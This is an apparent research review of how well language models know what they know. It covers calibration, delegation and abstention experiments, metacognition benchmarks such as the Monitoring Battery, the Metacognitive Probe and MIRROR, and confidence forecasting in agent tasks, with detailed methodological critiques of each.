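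Two invented models, D and E, answer 20 questions. Questions 1 to 10 look easy, and questions 11 to 20 look hard. Both models state 90% confidence on the easy-looking questions and 50% on the hard-looking ones. Each gets nine of the easy-looking questions and five of the hard-looking ones right, but D misses questions 1 and 16 to 20, while E misses questions 2 and 11 to 15.

Models D and E both do well on the usual measures. They are perfectly calibrated, and when a wrong answer loses four points, both follow the answer-or-abstain rule exactly and gain five points. But D's confidence predicts E's errors just as well as it predicts D's, so it contains no information specific to D.

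Suppose instead that D and E can tell which of the hard-looking questions they know. They state 70% on the ones they get right and 30% on the ones they get wrong, and everything else stays the same.

| Measure, for either model | Confidence from the look of the question | Confidence with self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.15 |
| AUROC for its own correctness | 0.74 | 0.89 |
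| AUROC for the other model's correctness | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| AUROC for its own correctness, on the 12 questions only one model gets right | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The measures in the last two rows detect the problem, but calibration error and AUROC for a model's own correctness do not. Calibration error is higher for the models with self-knowledge, because their stated confidences of 70% and 30% are both too close to 50%. An AUROC of 0.74 could come from self-knowledge or from the look of the question.

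Self-knowledge also affects how many points a model can earn. With a penalty of 1.5 points, the threshold for answering is 60%. A model that judges by the look of the question submits only the ten easy-looking questions and gains 7.5 points. A model with self-knowledge also submits the five hard-looking questions it gets right, and gains 12.5 points.

### Delegating questions to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests self-knowledge through a model's choices, without asking it to state its confidence, much as researchers do with animals that can't report theirs. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a fictitious teammate, aiming to maximise the number the team gets right. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions and shows whether the teammate got each one right, so the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy.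 It should then delegate the questions the teammate is more likely to get right than it is.

Ackerman reports results for 17 models, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025). The questions came from GPQA and SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The models also answered the questions without a teammate in a separate baseline test. One measure of how hard a question was for a model was whether the model got it right in this test. The other was entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the options. Entropy was available only for multiple-choice questions and for models with available token probabilities.

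To control for surface difficulty, Ackerman used partial correlations, which measure how closely two variables are related after removing what other variables can predict. The controls included the question's topic, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters, the type of answer in SimpleQA, and human difficulty ratings in GPQA. For models with available token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of what percentage of college-educated people would get each question right.

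Many models delegated questions they had got wrong more often than questions they had got right, but the effect was weak. The highest partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer was 0.3, and few models showed a significant effect on all four question sets. Newer models tended to do better. When entropy was used instead of correctness, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Correctness is a harder test because the model's uncertainty must be accurate as well as influence the choice, and the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75.

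Surface cues were often related to delegation at least as closely as correctness or entropy were. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance, so the models were delegating questions they were relatively good at. For example, several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team did better than both the model and the teammate would have done alone. Its margin was 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

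The reply format may have inflated the link between entropy and delegating. In the main version, the model replied with either an answer letter or a letter that meant "delegate". If it spread its probability over four answer letters, the letter for delegating could be the most probable reply simply because no single answer had much probability. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which selected models first chose only between answering and delegating. The link was weaker, but the models generally still showed it.

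Ackerman accepts that the controls may have missed some surface cues. A stricter control would be another model's entropy on the same question. If Grok 3's decisions tracked GPT-4.1's uncertainty as closely as Grok 3's own, those decisions would not be evidence of self-knowledge. The four-phase study by Kumaran and colleagues came closer to this stricter control by controlling for GPT-4o's success rate on each question.

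### Delegation compared with self-reports

Ackerman also asked models how confident they were of getting each question right, giving them eight ranges to choose from, from below 5% to above 90%. In most comparisons, entropy was more closely related to delegation than to these self-reports, after controlling for surface cues. The self-reports were usually more closely related to surface cues than delegation was, after controlling for entropy. A model's choices may therefore depend more on its own uncertainty than its stated confidence does.

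A model's stated confidence may depend more on the look of the question than its choice does. If so, a mismatch between the two doesn't always mean the choice is at fault. This could explain some of the inconsistency in tests such as RiskEval, which judge a model's choices by its stated confidence.

A simpler game without a teammate gave weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The models could pass on a question or answer it, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. Their estimates of how college-educated people would do predicted their decisions to pass better than they predicted decisions to delegate in the Delegate Game (an AUROC difference of 0.07). Most abstention experiments resemble this simpler game, so surface cues may affect their results more than those of the Delegate Game.

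### Answering again without seeing the first answer

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test again and is told, truthfully or not, that its previous answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. It isn't shown the previous answer, so to follow the instruction, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

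Models also change some answers whenever the wording of a prompt changes. Ackerman measured this baseline with a neutral prompt, which told the model that its response had been lost in transmission and asked it to choose again. The score is

(change rate in the game − change rate with the neutral prompt) ÷ (1 − change rate with the neutral prompt).

If a model changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 50% in the game, it scores 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

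A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making its answers noisier. Ackerman checked for these strategies on the multiple-choice questions in models with available token probabilities. On both question sets, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had higher scores that none of the three strategies could explain. OpenAI's models did less well in the Delegate Game, where they were strongly inclined to answer questions themselves. Anticipating an answer and acting on confidence in it may therefore be separate abilities.

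The look of the question could still explain part of the result. If most models choose the same tempting option, a model can avoid its own first answer by avoiding the popular one. A further check could test whether each model avoids its own earlier answers more reliably than it avoids other models' answers.

### Comparing pairs of models

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, a May 2026 preprint, Moran and Whiting compare models with one another. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge whether it in particular can answer a given question, without attempting it and beyond what a signal shared by all models explains. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks of facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before each question, they asked the model to say, yes or no, whether it could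 answer correctly without extra help, such as a Wikipedia passage or a worked solution.

Their main measure, pairwise calibration, asks whether the more confident of two models is also the one that succeeds. For each question, they calculate

confidence difference = first model's reply − second model's reply, and
performance difference = first model's result − second model's result,

where "yes" and a right answer count as 1, and "no" and a wrong answer as 0. They then calculate the rank correlation between the two differences across all questions, using Kendall's tau-b, which adjusts for ties. When D and E judge by the look of the question, their confidence never differs, so there is nothing to correlate. If they have self-knowledge and reply "yes" whenever their confidence is above 50%, tau-b is about 0.90.

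The real values were close to zero, averaging 0.037 on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, with the passages removed), 0.025 on Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) and 0.072 on the easier MATH problems. Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge, since a model that is more accurate and more confident overall will produce a positive correlation. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

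On MATH, many reasoning models worked out the problem while answering the question about their confidence. The correlation was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning and one non-reasoning model (median 0.129), and pairs of the same type showed no significant correlation. Moran and Whiting therefore attribute the exception to computation, not to knowledge the models had before trying.

They also found that the models as a group often predicted a model's success better than the model itself did. They asked a representative model the same confidence question 20 times and used its share of "yes" replies as its confidence. The average of all 20 models' single replies had a higher AUROC in six of seven combinations of model and benchmark and nearly tied in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.75 using the group's replies and 0.62 using its own. This is weaker evidence against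 self-knowledge than the pairwise test. Averaging over many models cancels out their individual mistakes, and a model's own confidence might still improve a prediction that already includes the group's.

### Replies in defence of self-knowledge

A yes-or-no answer leaves out much of the information a model might have. If one model is 95% sure of success and another is 55% sure, both say yes and the question counts as a tie. Moran and Whiting chose this format partly because models from different companies use percentage scales differently, but they acknowledge that a single reply hides uncertainty. Their results show that these replies contain little self-knowledge, but the models may have more than the replies show.

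It also matters whether confidence is measured before or after the model has an answer. Kumaran found that Gemma 4's activations predicted its later decision to commit much better once it had an answer to assess. A model may have information about a specific answer that it lacks when it has seen only the question. Solving the problem first doesn't count as self-knowledge under Moran and Whiting's definition, but it still gives users a confidence estimate specific to that model.

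*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B predicted more accurately than a fine-tuned Llama3-70B whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct. This suggests that general ability matters more for such predictions than a model's access to its own internal states. But the two models may answer mostly the same questions correctly, in which case any self-knowledge Qwen has would also help it predict Llama's results.

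In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained simple classifiers to predict a model's correctness from its own activations or from another model's activations on the same question. On complete test sets, a model's own activations generally had no advantage over the best alternative. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On the questions where only one of them was right, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by about 5%. They had no such advantage in mathematics.

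This comparison, in the last row of the table for D and E, is the best direct evidence here that models have some information about their own knowledge, but it probably exaggerates how much. If another model's activations indicate whether that model will succeed, they predict the wrong result on questions where the two models' results differ. This lowers the score for the other model's activations without making the model's own activations any more informative. Still, the advantage of a model's own activations requires them to contain information about that particular model, and it appeared for all three.

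Such information may not reach a model's stated confidence or its choices. Ackerman's results suggest that some of it reaches the choices, but Moran and Whiting found little of it in yes-or-no replies. A model's explanations may convey more of it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models that gave the same answers. However, the study covers behaviour in general and doesn't measure confidence.

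### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If models have information about what they know but don't use it, training might teach them to report it. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (preprint, September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. They fine-tuned each model together with a linear readout of its activations, then tested it on topics they had left out of training.

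Before training, the models' stated percentages had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the readout's correlation with accuracy was 0.73. Part of the difference may come from replacing a written percentage with a readout, but the researchers mainly wanted to know what the trained predictions were based on.

They compared two quantities. Accuracy is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Output consistency measures how far the model concentrates its probability on any one option:

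consistency = 1 − entropy ÷ log(number of options).

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally probable and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model often predicted success on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The researchers attribute this reversal to the similarity between the training and test questions. The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training included harder multiplication and equally easy addition. When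 they tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and academic subjects, the predictions again matched consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the test questions, the less similar the questions were to the training data, the more closely the predictions matched consistency relative to accuracy.

The readout used the model's final activations, so it might just have picked up the answer probabilities the model was about to produce. Yax and colleagues retrained the models with the readout halfway through the network. The predictions on medicine and academic subjects still followed consistency, but the arithmetic predictions no longer followed accuracy much more closely than consistency.

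Yax and colleagues liken using consistency to first-person knowledge, because it relies on a property of the model's own state. They liken accurate predictions on familiar topics to third-person knowledge, because an observer could learn to make them from the same record of successes and failures. But consistency may depend partly on the look of the question, since some questions probably draw inconsistent answers from most models. Testing how well one model's trained predictions match another model's consistency would show how much of the signal is specific to each model.

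### Errors a model makes consistently

A model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it as consistently as it repeats a fact. If its confidence follows consistency, no confidence threshold will separate the falsehood from the fact. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions on an unfamiliar topic. It consistently answers 80 correctly and consistently gives the same wrong answer to each of another 10. It wavers on the last 10 and gets them wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses four, answering everything scores 80 − 80 = 0. Abstaining when it wavers raises the score to 80 − 40 = 40. The 10 remaining errors have the same confidence as the right answers, so a stricter threshold would remove both.

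With a ten-point penalty, the same policy scores 80 − 100 = −20. Only 89% of the consistent answers are right, below the threshold of about 91%, so the model should abstain on all 100 questions. If it could recognise its consistent errors, it would score 80 at either penalty.

Asking such a model the question again won't reveal these errors, because it will repeat the answer. Rescaling its confidence won't reveal them either. Yax and colleagues suggest that consistent errors may not be detectable from inside the model. Detecting them would then require outside information, such as a reference source or another model that makes different mistakes.

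Training on questions with known answers can help, but the trained predictions followed accuracy mainly on questions similar to those used in training. Training that rewards abstention might have the same limit. Yax and colleagues tested only small models answering multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, so a larger model that can check its answer another way may catch some of these errors.

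## Comparisons of many models on both properties

If models act on what they know about their own answers, those that are best at spotting their own errors should also be best at deciding when to ask for help. Researchers can test this by scoring many models on both abilities and checking whether the scores are correlated.

Cacioli measured both properties in 20 models with the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, published as a preprint in April 2026. The battery has 524 questions in six domains. In five of them (learning made-up words, calibration, social reasoning, attention and comparing numbers), a model answers each question, then chooses whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it is right. The sixth has 72 questions, and before each one the model chooses whether to answer directly, take a hint or decline. Cacioli added this domain for a contest that Google DeepMind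 and the data science platform Kaggle announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026).

### Three profiles

Cacioli sorted the models by how often they kept their answers and by their withdrawal difference, which is how much more often they withdrew wrong answers than right ones.

| Profile | Cut-off | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket confidence | Keeps at least 95% of answers | 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% |
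| Blanket withdrawal | Keeps at most 10% of answers | 1 | DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99%, depending on the domain |
| Selective sensitivity | Withdrawal difference of at least 15 points | 8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a difference of 39 points |

The other six models fit none of the profiles overall. GLM-5 missed the third by 0.4 percentage points.

Cacioli later found a scoring error in the analysis of these data and published corrected classifications in *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026). The withdrawal differences in the original preprint predate the correction, so they may change.

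Four of the five models with blanket confidence are Gemini models, and the fifth is Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking. In the corrected figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers (96%). A model that normally keeps 85% of its wrong answers would keep at least that many about one time in ten. Cacioli therefore no longer treats Gemini's blanket confidence as established, and estimates that confirming such a pattern takes 35 to 139 errors.

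DeepSeek R1 withdrew about 95% of its right answers. It made only six errors on the corrected count, too few to show whether its withdrawals were related to correctness. A first reanalysis, *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), described R1 as inverted, meaning that it withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones, but Cacioli has since retracted that description.

The same reanalysis found 171 answers that R1 withdrew while betting that they were right, and no other model did this on more than 0.6% of questions. If R1 was willing to bet on these answers, doubt probably wasn't why it withdrew them. However, the published counts for R1 cover only 248 of the 524 questions and include no declined bets, so they don't show how it bet overall.

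Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average withdrawal difference, but this result depends heavily on two answers. Its difference ranged from 8 points in the learning domain to 93 points in the number comparisons, where it got 86 of 88 questions right. The difference there was so large because it withdrew both wrong answers but only six of the right ones. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, its difference in that domain would have been 43 points. Its average over the five domains would then have dropped from 39 points to 29, and it would have ranked fourth instead of first.

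Claude Opus 4.6 got all 88 number comparisons right, so its withdrawal difference in that domain can't be calculated. This ceiling effect makes the best models the hardest to assess, because they make too few errors to show whether they can recognise their own mistakes.

Cacioli's preprint also reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and the withdrawal difference, which suggests that the two are roughly unrelated. The preprint describes their rankings as largely inverted, but that would require a strong negative correlation.

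### What 20 models can show

The correlation between a model's withdrawal difference and the share of the 72 questions it answered directly, given earlier as 0.17, has a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.57. The interval includes zero, but also correlations above 0.5, which would mean that the two abilities are substantially related. Finding no relationship is informative only if the test would probably have detected a real one. The table shows how often a study would detect a true correlation of 0.3 or 0.5 at the 5% significance level, assuming the models are independent.

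| Number of models | Chance of detecting 0.3 | Chance of detecting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11% | 23% |
| 20 | 25% | 62% |
| 33 | 40% | 85% |
| 100 | 86% | nearly 100% |

Three out of four studies with 20 models would miss a correlation of 0.3. Researchers would need about 385 models to show that two abilities are close to independent, with an interval for the correlation from −0.1 to 0.1. Asking more questions per model would make each score more precise but would not make up for having too few models.

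The 20 models aren't independent either. They come from six groups of developers and model lines, and models in the same line often share training data and methods. Three Gemma models provide less information about language models in general than three models from unrelated developers, so the interval probably understates the true uncertainty.

A few unusual models can also determine the result. The rank correlation for the same data has the opposite sign (−0.14). R1 is a likely cause of the difference, because it declined 98.6% of the 72 questions while many other models answered nearly all of them directly.

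### Whether some models monitor without regulating

Cacioli bases the claim that the two abilities are separate on individual models such as Sonnet. Sonnet had the highest withdrawal difference but answered 98.6% of the 72 questions directly. GPT-5.4, whose difference was 28 points, did the same. Cacioli concludes that both models monitor their answers but don't regulate their behaviour beforehand.

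The payoffs don't support this conclusion. A direct answer earns full credit if right and nothing if wrong, a hint halves the credit, and declining earns a quarter. Let p be the probability that the model is right without help and h the probability that it is right with a hint. The expected scores are

p for answering directly, h/2 for taking a hint, and 1/4 for declining.

Taking a hint halves the credit for a right answer. Even a hint that guarantees a right answer is therefore worth only 0.5, so a model should answer directly whenever p, its chance of being right without the hint, is above 50%. If a hint raises the chance of success to 80%, the threshold falls to 40%. One of the sample questions asks for the chemical formula of water, which every model in the battery should answer without a hint.

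Sonnet answered 71 of the 72 questions directly, and its score of 0.910 implies that it got about 65 of them right. If it had known in advance which six it would miss, and a hint had led it to the right answer on each, it would have gained three points, or about 0.04 on its score. Its behaviour is therefore close to the best available policy. To show that it failed to regulate, Cacioli would need questions that Sonnet answered directly despite confidence below 50%, but the battery doesn't measure confidence before the choice.

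The contrasting examples are also ambiguous. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for a hint on about 14% of the questions, and Cacioli calls it the only top model that both monitors and regulates. Gemma 3 27B answered only 36% directly, which Cacioli interprets as regulation without good monitoring. But a hint is useful only on questions the model would probably get wrong without it, and these percentages don't show whether the models asked for hints on those questions. Cacioli acknowledges that general risk aversion could produce the same rates.

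A better measure would have the model answer the questions in a separate run without help, then compare how often it asks for help on those it got right and those it got wrong, as Ackerman did in the Delegate Game. The battery's two measures also have different stakes because the keep-or-withdraw question specifies no penalty. A model could therefore reasonably be cautious on one and bold on the other.

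### The same models on a test of stated confidence

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Cacioli asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions from the benchmark MMLU. Twenty of the models had also taken the battery. Across these 20, there was a rank correlation of 0.00 between how well a model's keep-or-withdraw and betting choices separated right answers from wrong ones in the battery and how well its stated confidence did so on MMLU.

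This comparison also has too few models, and the two tests differ in their questions as well as the type of response. Still, individual results show that one test can reveal little about the other. R1 withdrew nearly all its answers in the battery and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all of its answers, yet both had an AUROC of 0.77 for stated confidence on MMLU. Gemma 3 12B withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones in the battery, but its AUROC on MMLU was 0.51, about chance.

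For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the MMLU result is better evidence of monitoring than anything in the battery. That result makes it less likely that the model kept its wrong answers because it generally lacks information about its errors. It doesn't show that the model failed to use such information in the battery, since withdrawing an answer has little benefit when the model is usually right and no penalty is stated.

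*MetaLoop* (Petrova, Burden and Wynne) measures confidence and betting within one benchmark, which avoids some of these difficulties. It reports that most of 12 frontier models gave usable confidence estimates but failed to act on them appropriately, and that only one model combined good calibration with rational bets. The 460 people who took the same tasks also showed a gap between monitoring and control, but they tended to be loss-averse, whereas the models were overconfident. The published summary gives no scores, payoffs or model names, so readers can't check whether the bets had the kind of flaw that affects the battery's hints. *MIRROR* (2026) reports a similar gap between self-knowledge and action in tests of 16 models.

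### The Metacognitive Probe

*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, preprint, May 2026) looks for splits within individual models. Eight models each answered 78 questions across five diagnostics, each scored from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores of the three models with the most notable splits.

| Diagnostic | What the model does | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
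| Confidence calibration | Answers 24 questions, with confidence from 1 to 10 | 88 | 76 | 72 |
| Epistemic vigilance | Finds errors in 20 short arguments and claims | 86 | 82 | 74 |
| Knowledge boundary | Judges whether it can answer 10 questions | 72 | 77 | 75 |
| Calibration range | Answers 12 factual questions, with confidence from 0 to 100 | 41 | 88 | 62 |
| Reasoning-chain validation | Finds errors in 12 worked solutions | 66 | 82 | 47 |

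None of the diagnostics penalizes acting on low confidence, so the Probe mainly measures monitoring. Two of the five, the ones behind R1's 27-point split, don't involve confidence. The first diagnostic's name also doesn't match the terms used so far, because it measures the correlation between confidence and correctness, which is a form of discrimination.

The main finding is the 47-point split in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its confidence varied usefully on the first diagnostic, but on the 12 factual questions it gave 100% confidence eleven times and 95% once. Oliveira points out that a system referring answers to a person when confidence drops below 80% would refer none of Flash's errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, R1 and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking each gave the same confidence on all 12 questions.

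The size of the split is less reliable than the finding of flat confidence. The automatic scorer marked four of Flash's 12 answers wrong, but two of them were right. It rejected "Robert B. Laughlin" because the answer key omitted the middle initial, and "Lord Ismay" because the key had "Hastings Ismay". The diagnostic starts from the Brier score, converted so that 100 is best, then deducts up to 30 points for confidence that hardly varies. Before deductions, Flash's confidences give a score of 67 with four errors and 83 with two. (The preprint gives 60, which doesn't match its table of answers.) Sonnet scored 88 with no deductions, so most of its lead over Flash comes from the scorer's mistakes and the deductions.

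Oliveira set the thresholds for those deductions after seeing the data. Under nine alternative pairs of thresholds, Flash's split ranged from 30 to 56 points. Subtracting one score from the other also doesn't measure a loss of ability, because the two scores have different meanings. A model whose confidence is unrelated to correctness scores 50 on the first diagnostic, while one that always states 100% and is always right would score 70 on the fourth.

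Oliveira predicted a correlation of at least 0.30 between people's education and their scores, but the preprint reports −0.07 among 69 participants. None of the five diagnostics met the preprint's own standard for agreement between participants. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.64 with their MMLU scores, but with eight models the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.93. Oliveira also withdrew an earlier claim of a 61-point split in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which shrank to 23 points when the task versions changed.

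### Model families, scoring errors and reruns

The battery's results don't show that larger models are generally better at withdrawing their errors. The table gives the withdrawal difference in percentage points for three families, from the smallest model to the largest.

| Models | Calibration questions | Average of five domains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B Instruct, 235B, Coder 480B | 30, 22, 11 | 30, 23, 31 |
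| GPT-5.4 nano, mini, full | 17, 22, 28 | 5, 23, 28 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 12B, 27B | 18, 18, 17 | not given, 21, 11 |

Cacioli emphasises the middle column, where Qwen declines with size, GPT-5.4 improves and Gemma stays flat. But Qwen's decline disappears in the average over all domains, and its largest model is a coding model, so the Qwen models differ in more than size. If a model made 20 errors on the 90 calibration questions, its withdrawal rate on wrong answers would have a margin of error of about 20 points, which is larger than the whole range for Qwen.

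A newer model can have a higher AUROC without being less confident in its wrong answers. In the atlas, Cacioli looked at questions that an older model had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions Gemma 3 27B had missed, but was almost as confident as the older model on the rest, so its AUROC rose mainly because it got more answers right. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's errors, but its confidence on the rest was eight points lower than Opus 4.1's. Some drop is expected because the questions were selected for the older model's high confidence. However, the same selection produced no drop between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, so Opus 4.5 is probably better than Opus 4.1 at giving lower confidence when it is wrong.

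The way a program reads the replies can matter more than any of these differences. In the atlas's first version, the program failed to find a confidence in 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 replies and entered 50 each time. This gave the model an AUROC of 0.53, as if it could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Without those values, the AUROC was 0.80. Cacioli found the error by reanalysing the raw replies and published the replies with the code.

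Cacioli and Oliveira are independent researchers. The battery and the Probe are preprints with no reported peer review, while Cacioli revised the atlas in response to reviewers. Repeating the tests would help more than further analysis of the same replies. The Probe, unlike the battery, includes repeated tests, but some models gave identical outputs each time. This shows that the system is stable, not that different questions would give the same result.

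The Probe and the atlas's main runs date from no later than April 2026, and the battery appeared that month, so none of the three covers models released since mid-2026. The only later run reported tested GLM-5 on the atlas questions again after three months. GLM-5 was right both times or wrong both times on 98.5% of the 598 questions common to both runs, and its confidences in the two runs had a correlation of 0.71. Its overall AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76, which would have moved it from 20th to 13th among the 33 models.

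## Tests on agent tasks

An agent that books a trip may search for flights, read the results, fill in a form and pay. At each step, it can go ahead, check something with a tool or ask a person. Feedback often comes late. For example, people may not notice a wrong date in the first search until the ticket arrives. The agent also gets new evidence as it works, so its confidence should change.

Whether a model should ask for help depends on how confident it is, how accurate the help is and how much the help costs, as in the experiment where models could pay for an expert's answer. The same confidence can therefore justify asking for help or going without it.

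The value of asking for help also depends on timing. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that two runs can be equally likely to fail even though a quick question would rescue one and the other is already past the point where help is useful. An agent that asks for help whenever its confidence drops below a fixed threshold treats both runs the same way.

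### Confidence in a step and in the whole task

Perfectly calibrated confidence in each step doesn't determine the chance that the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which each step succeeds half the time and the agent states 50% confidence in each. If one coin flip decides both steps and both need heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25% in both cases.

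Agents were also asked at every step to forecast whether the whole task would succeed. The tasks came from ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, and HotpotQA, which asks questions that require searching several documents. The limit was 50 steps for ALFWorld and six steps for HotpotQA. The table shows the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Model and tasks | Early in the run | Late in the run |
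|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 12 too low | 42 too high |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 30 too high | 83 too high |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 10 too low | 29 too high |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 25 too high | 61 too high |

All four agents became more overconfident as the run went on, although Gemini's figure for late in the run covers only 13 forecasts. This is probably because long runs are usually going badly, and the agents didn't lower their forecasts enough. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps and 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

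Averaging over the whole run hides this change. Recalibrating all of Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts together reduced its overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late forecasts about as overconfident as before.

The agents were also confident when they made their first mistake. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B made at least one error, meaning a step that took it further from the goal, in 201 of its 512 runs. On average, the first error came about a third of the way through, and the agent's confidence in it was 86%. Only 10% of these runs succeeded, compared with 51% of all runs. A rule that made the agent ask for help when its confidence was below 80% would probably have missed many of these errors while there was still time to recover.

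### Five ways to measure confidence in MIRROR

*MIRROR*, a preprint from April 2026, tests whether models use what they know about their own abilities when they act. Its 16 models are mostly open-weight, such as DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1, and the only leading commercial one is Gemini 2.5 Pro. They answered questions in eight domains, including arithmetic, facts and social reasoning. The benchmark measures confidence in five ways, each in a separate conversation:

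- the model stakes 1 to 10 points on its answer, and wins or loses the stake;
- it can skip a question for one point, where a right answer earns three and a wrong one loses one;
- it chooses between a harder question with higher stakes and an easier one with lower stakes;
- it can use a calculator or web search, ask an expert, or flag the question for review;
- it answers freely, and a program counts hedges and caveats.

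These measures agree poorly. For the eight models with enough data, the average rank correlation between pairs of measures ranged from −0.06 to 0.36. Conclusions about a model's confidence may therefore depend on which measure a researcher chooses.

The stakes are also hard to interpret as probabilities. If a model has probability p of being right and stakes w points, its expected gain is w(2p − 1). The best stake is therefore 10 when p is above 50% and 1 when it is below. A model that is 60% sure should stake 10, but the benchmark treats a stake of 10 as 100% confidence when it calculates calibration error.

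The benchmark's main score for self-knowledge, the MIRROR gap, is the difference between a model's accuracy when it has to stake points and its accuracy when it answers freely. The preprint reports that this gap doesn't predict failures on agent tasks once accuracy is taken into account. Because the gap isn't calculated from confidence, this result doesn't show whether confidence predicts those failures.

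### The agent experiment

The agent experiment has 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains. For each part, the model can go ahead, use a tool or defer. A domain counts as weak for a model if the model's accuracy on the earlier questions in that domain is below its median across the eight domains. The failure rate is the share of weak-domain parts on which the model went ahead and got the answer wrong.

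| Condition | Failure rate in weak domains |
|---|---|
| Model has no information about its scores | 0.600 |
| Model sees its own scores | 0.605 |
| Model sees its scores and instructions for using them | 0.514 |
| Outside program routes parts according to the scores | 0.143 |

Showing models their scores made no significant difference. Adding instructions lowered the failure rate by a statistically significant nine percentage points, so the abstract's claim that only the outside constraint works is wrong.

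The preprint concludes that the models' problem is control, not monitoring. But the experiment defines weak domains by measured accuracy, not by the model's confidence. A model that goes ahead with a wrong answer at 95% confidence is acting consistently with its confidence, and its problem is monitoring. The failure rate counts it the same as a model that goes ahead despite low confidence.

A secondary score, the Knowing-Doing Index, isn't evidence that models fail to act on what they know either. It equals the MIRROR gap minus the share of weak-domain parts without a failure, so a model that never failed would have the most negative value. The preprint interprets a negative value as a sign that a model knows better than it acts, and 13 of the 16 models had one.

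### What the routing achieved

Routing lowers the failure rate partly because of how failures are counted. A part counts as a failure only if the model handles it, so a program that escalated everything would have a failure rate of zero. Routing also left the models with less of the work. Averaged over 11 models, it raised the share of parts escalated from 10% to 54%.

The next table compares routing with a hypothetical program that escalates the same share of parts but picks the extra ones at random. The middle column is calculated from the preprint's averages. All figures are percentages of all parts, in weak and strong domains.

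| | No routing | Random extra escalation | Routing by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 10.2 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Model goes ahead and is right | 32.4 | 16.5 | 21.0 |
| Model goes ahead and is wrong | 57.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 |

Routing by score reduced the models' errors by about 33 percentage points. Random escalation would have reduced them by about 28 points, so most of the reduction came from the models handling fewer parts. The scores helped somewhat, since the models were right on 46% of the parts they still handled, compared with 36% without routing.

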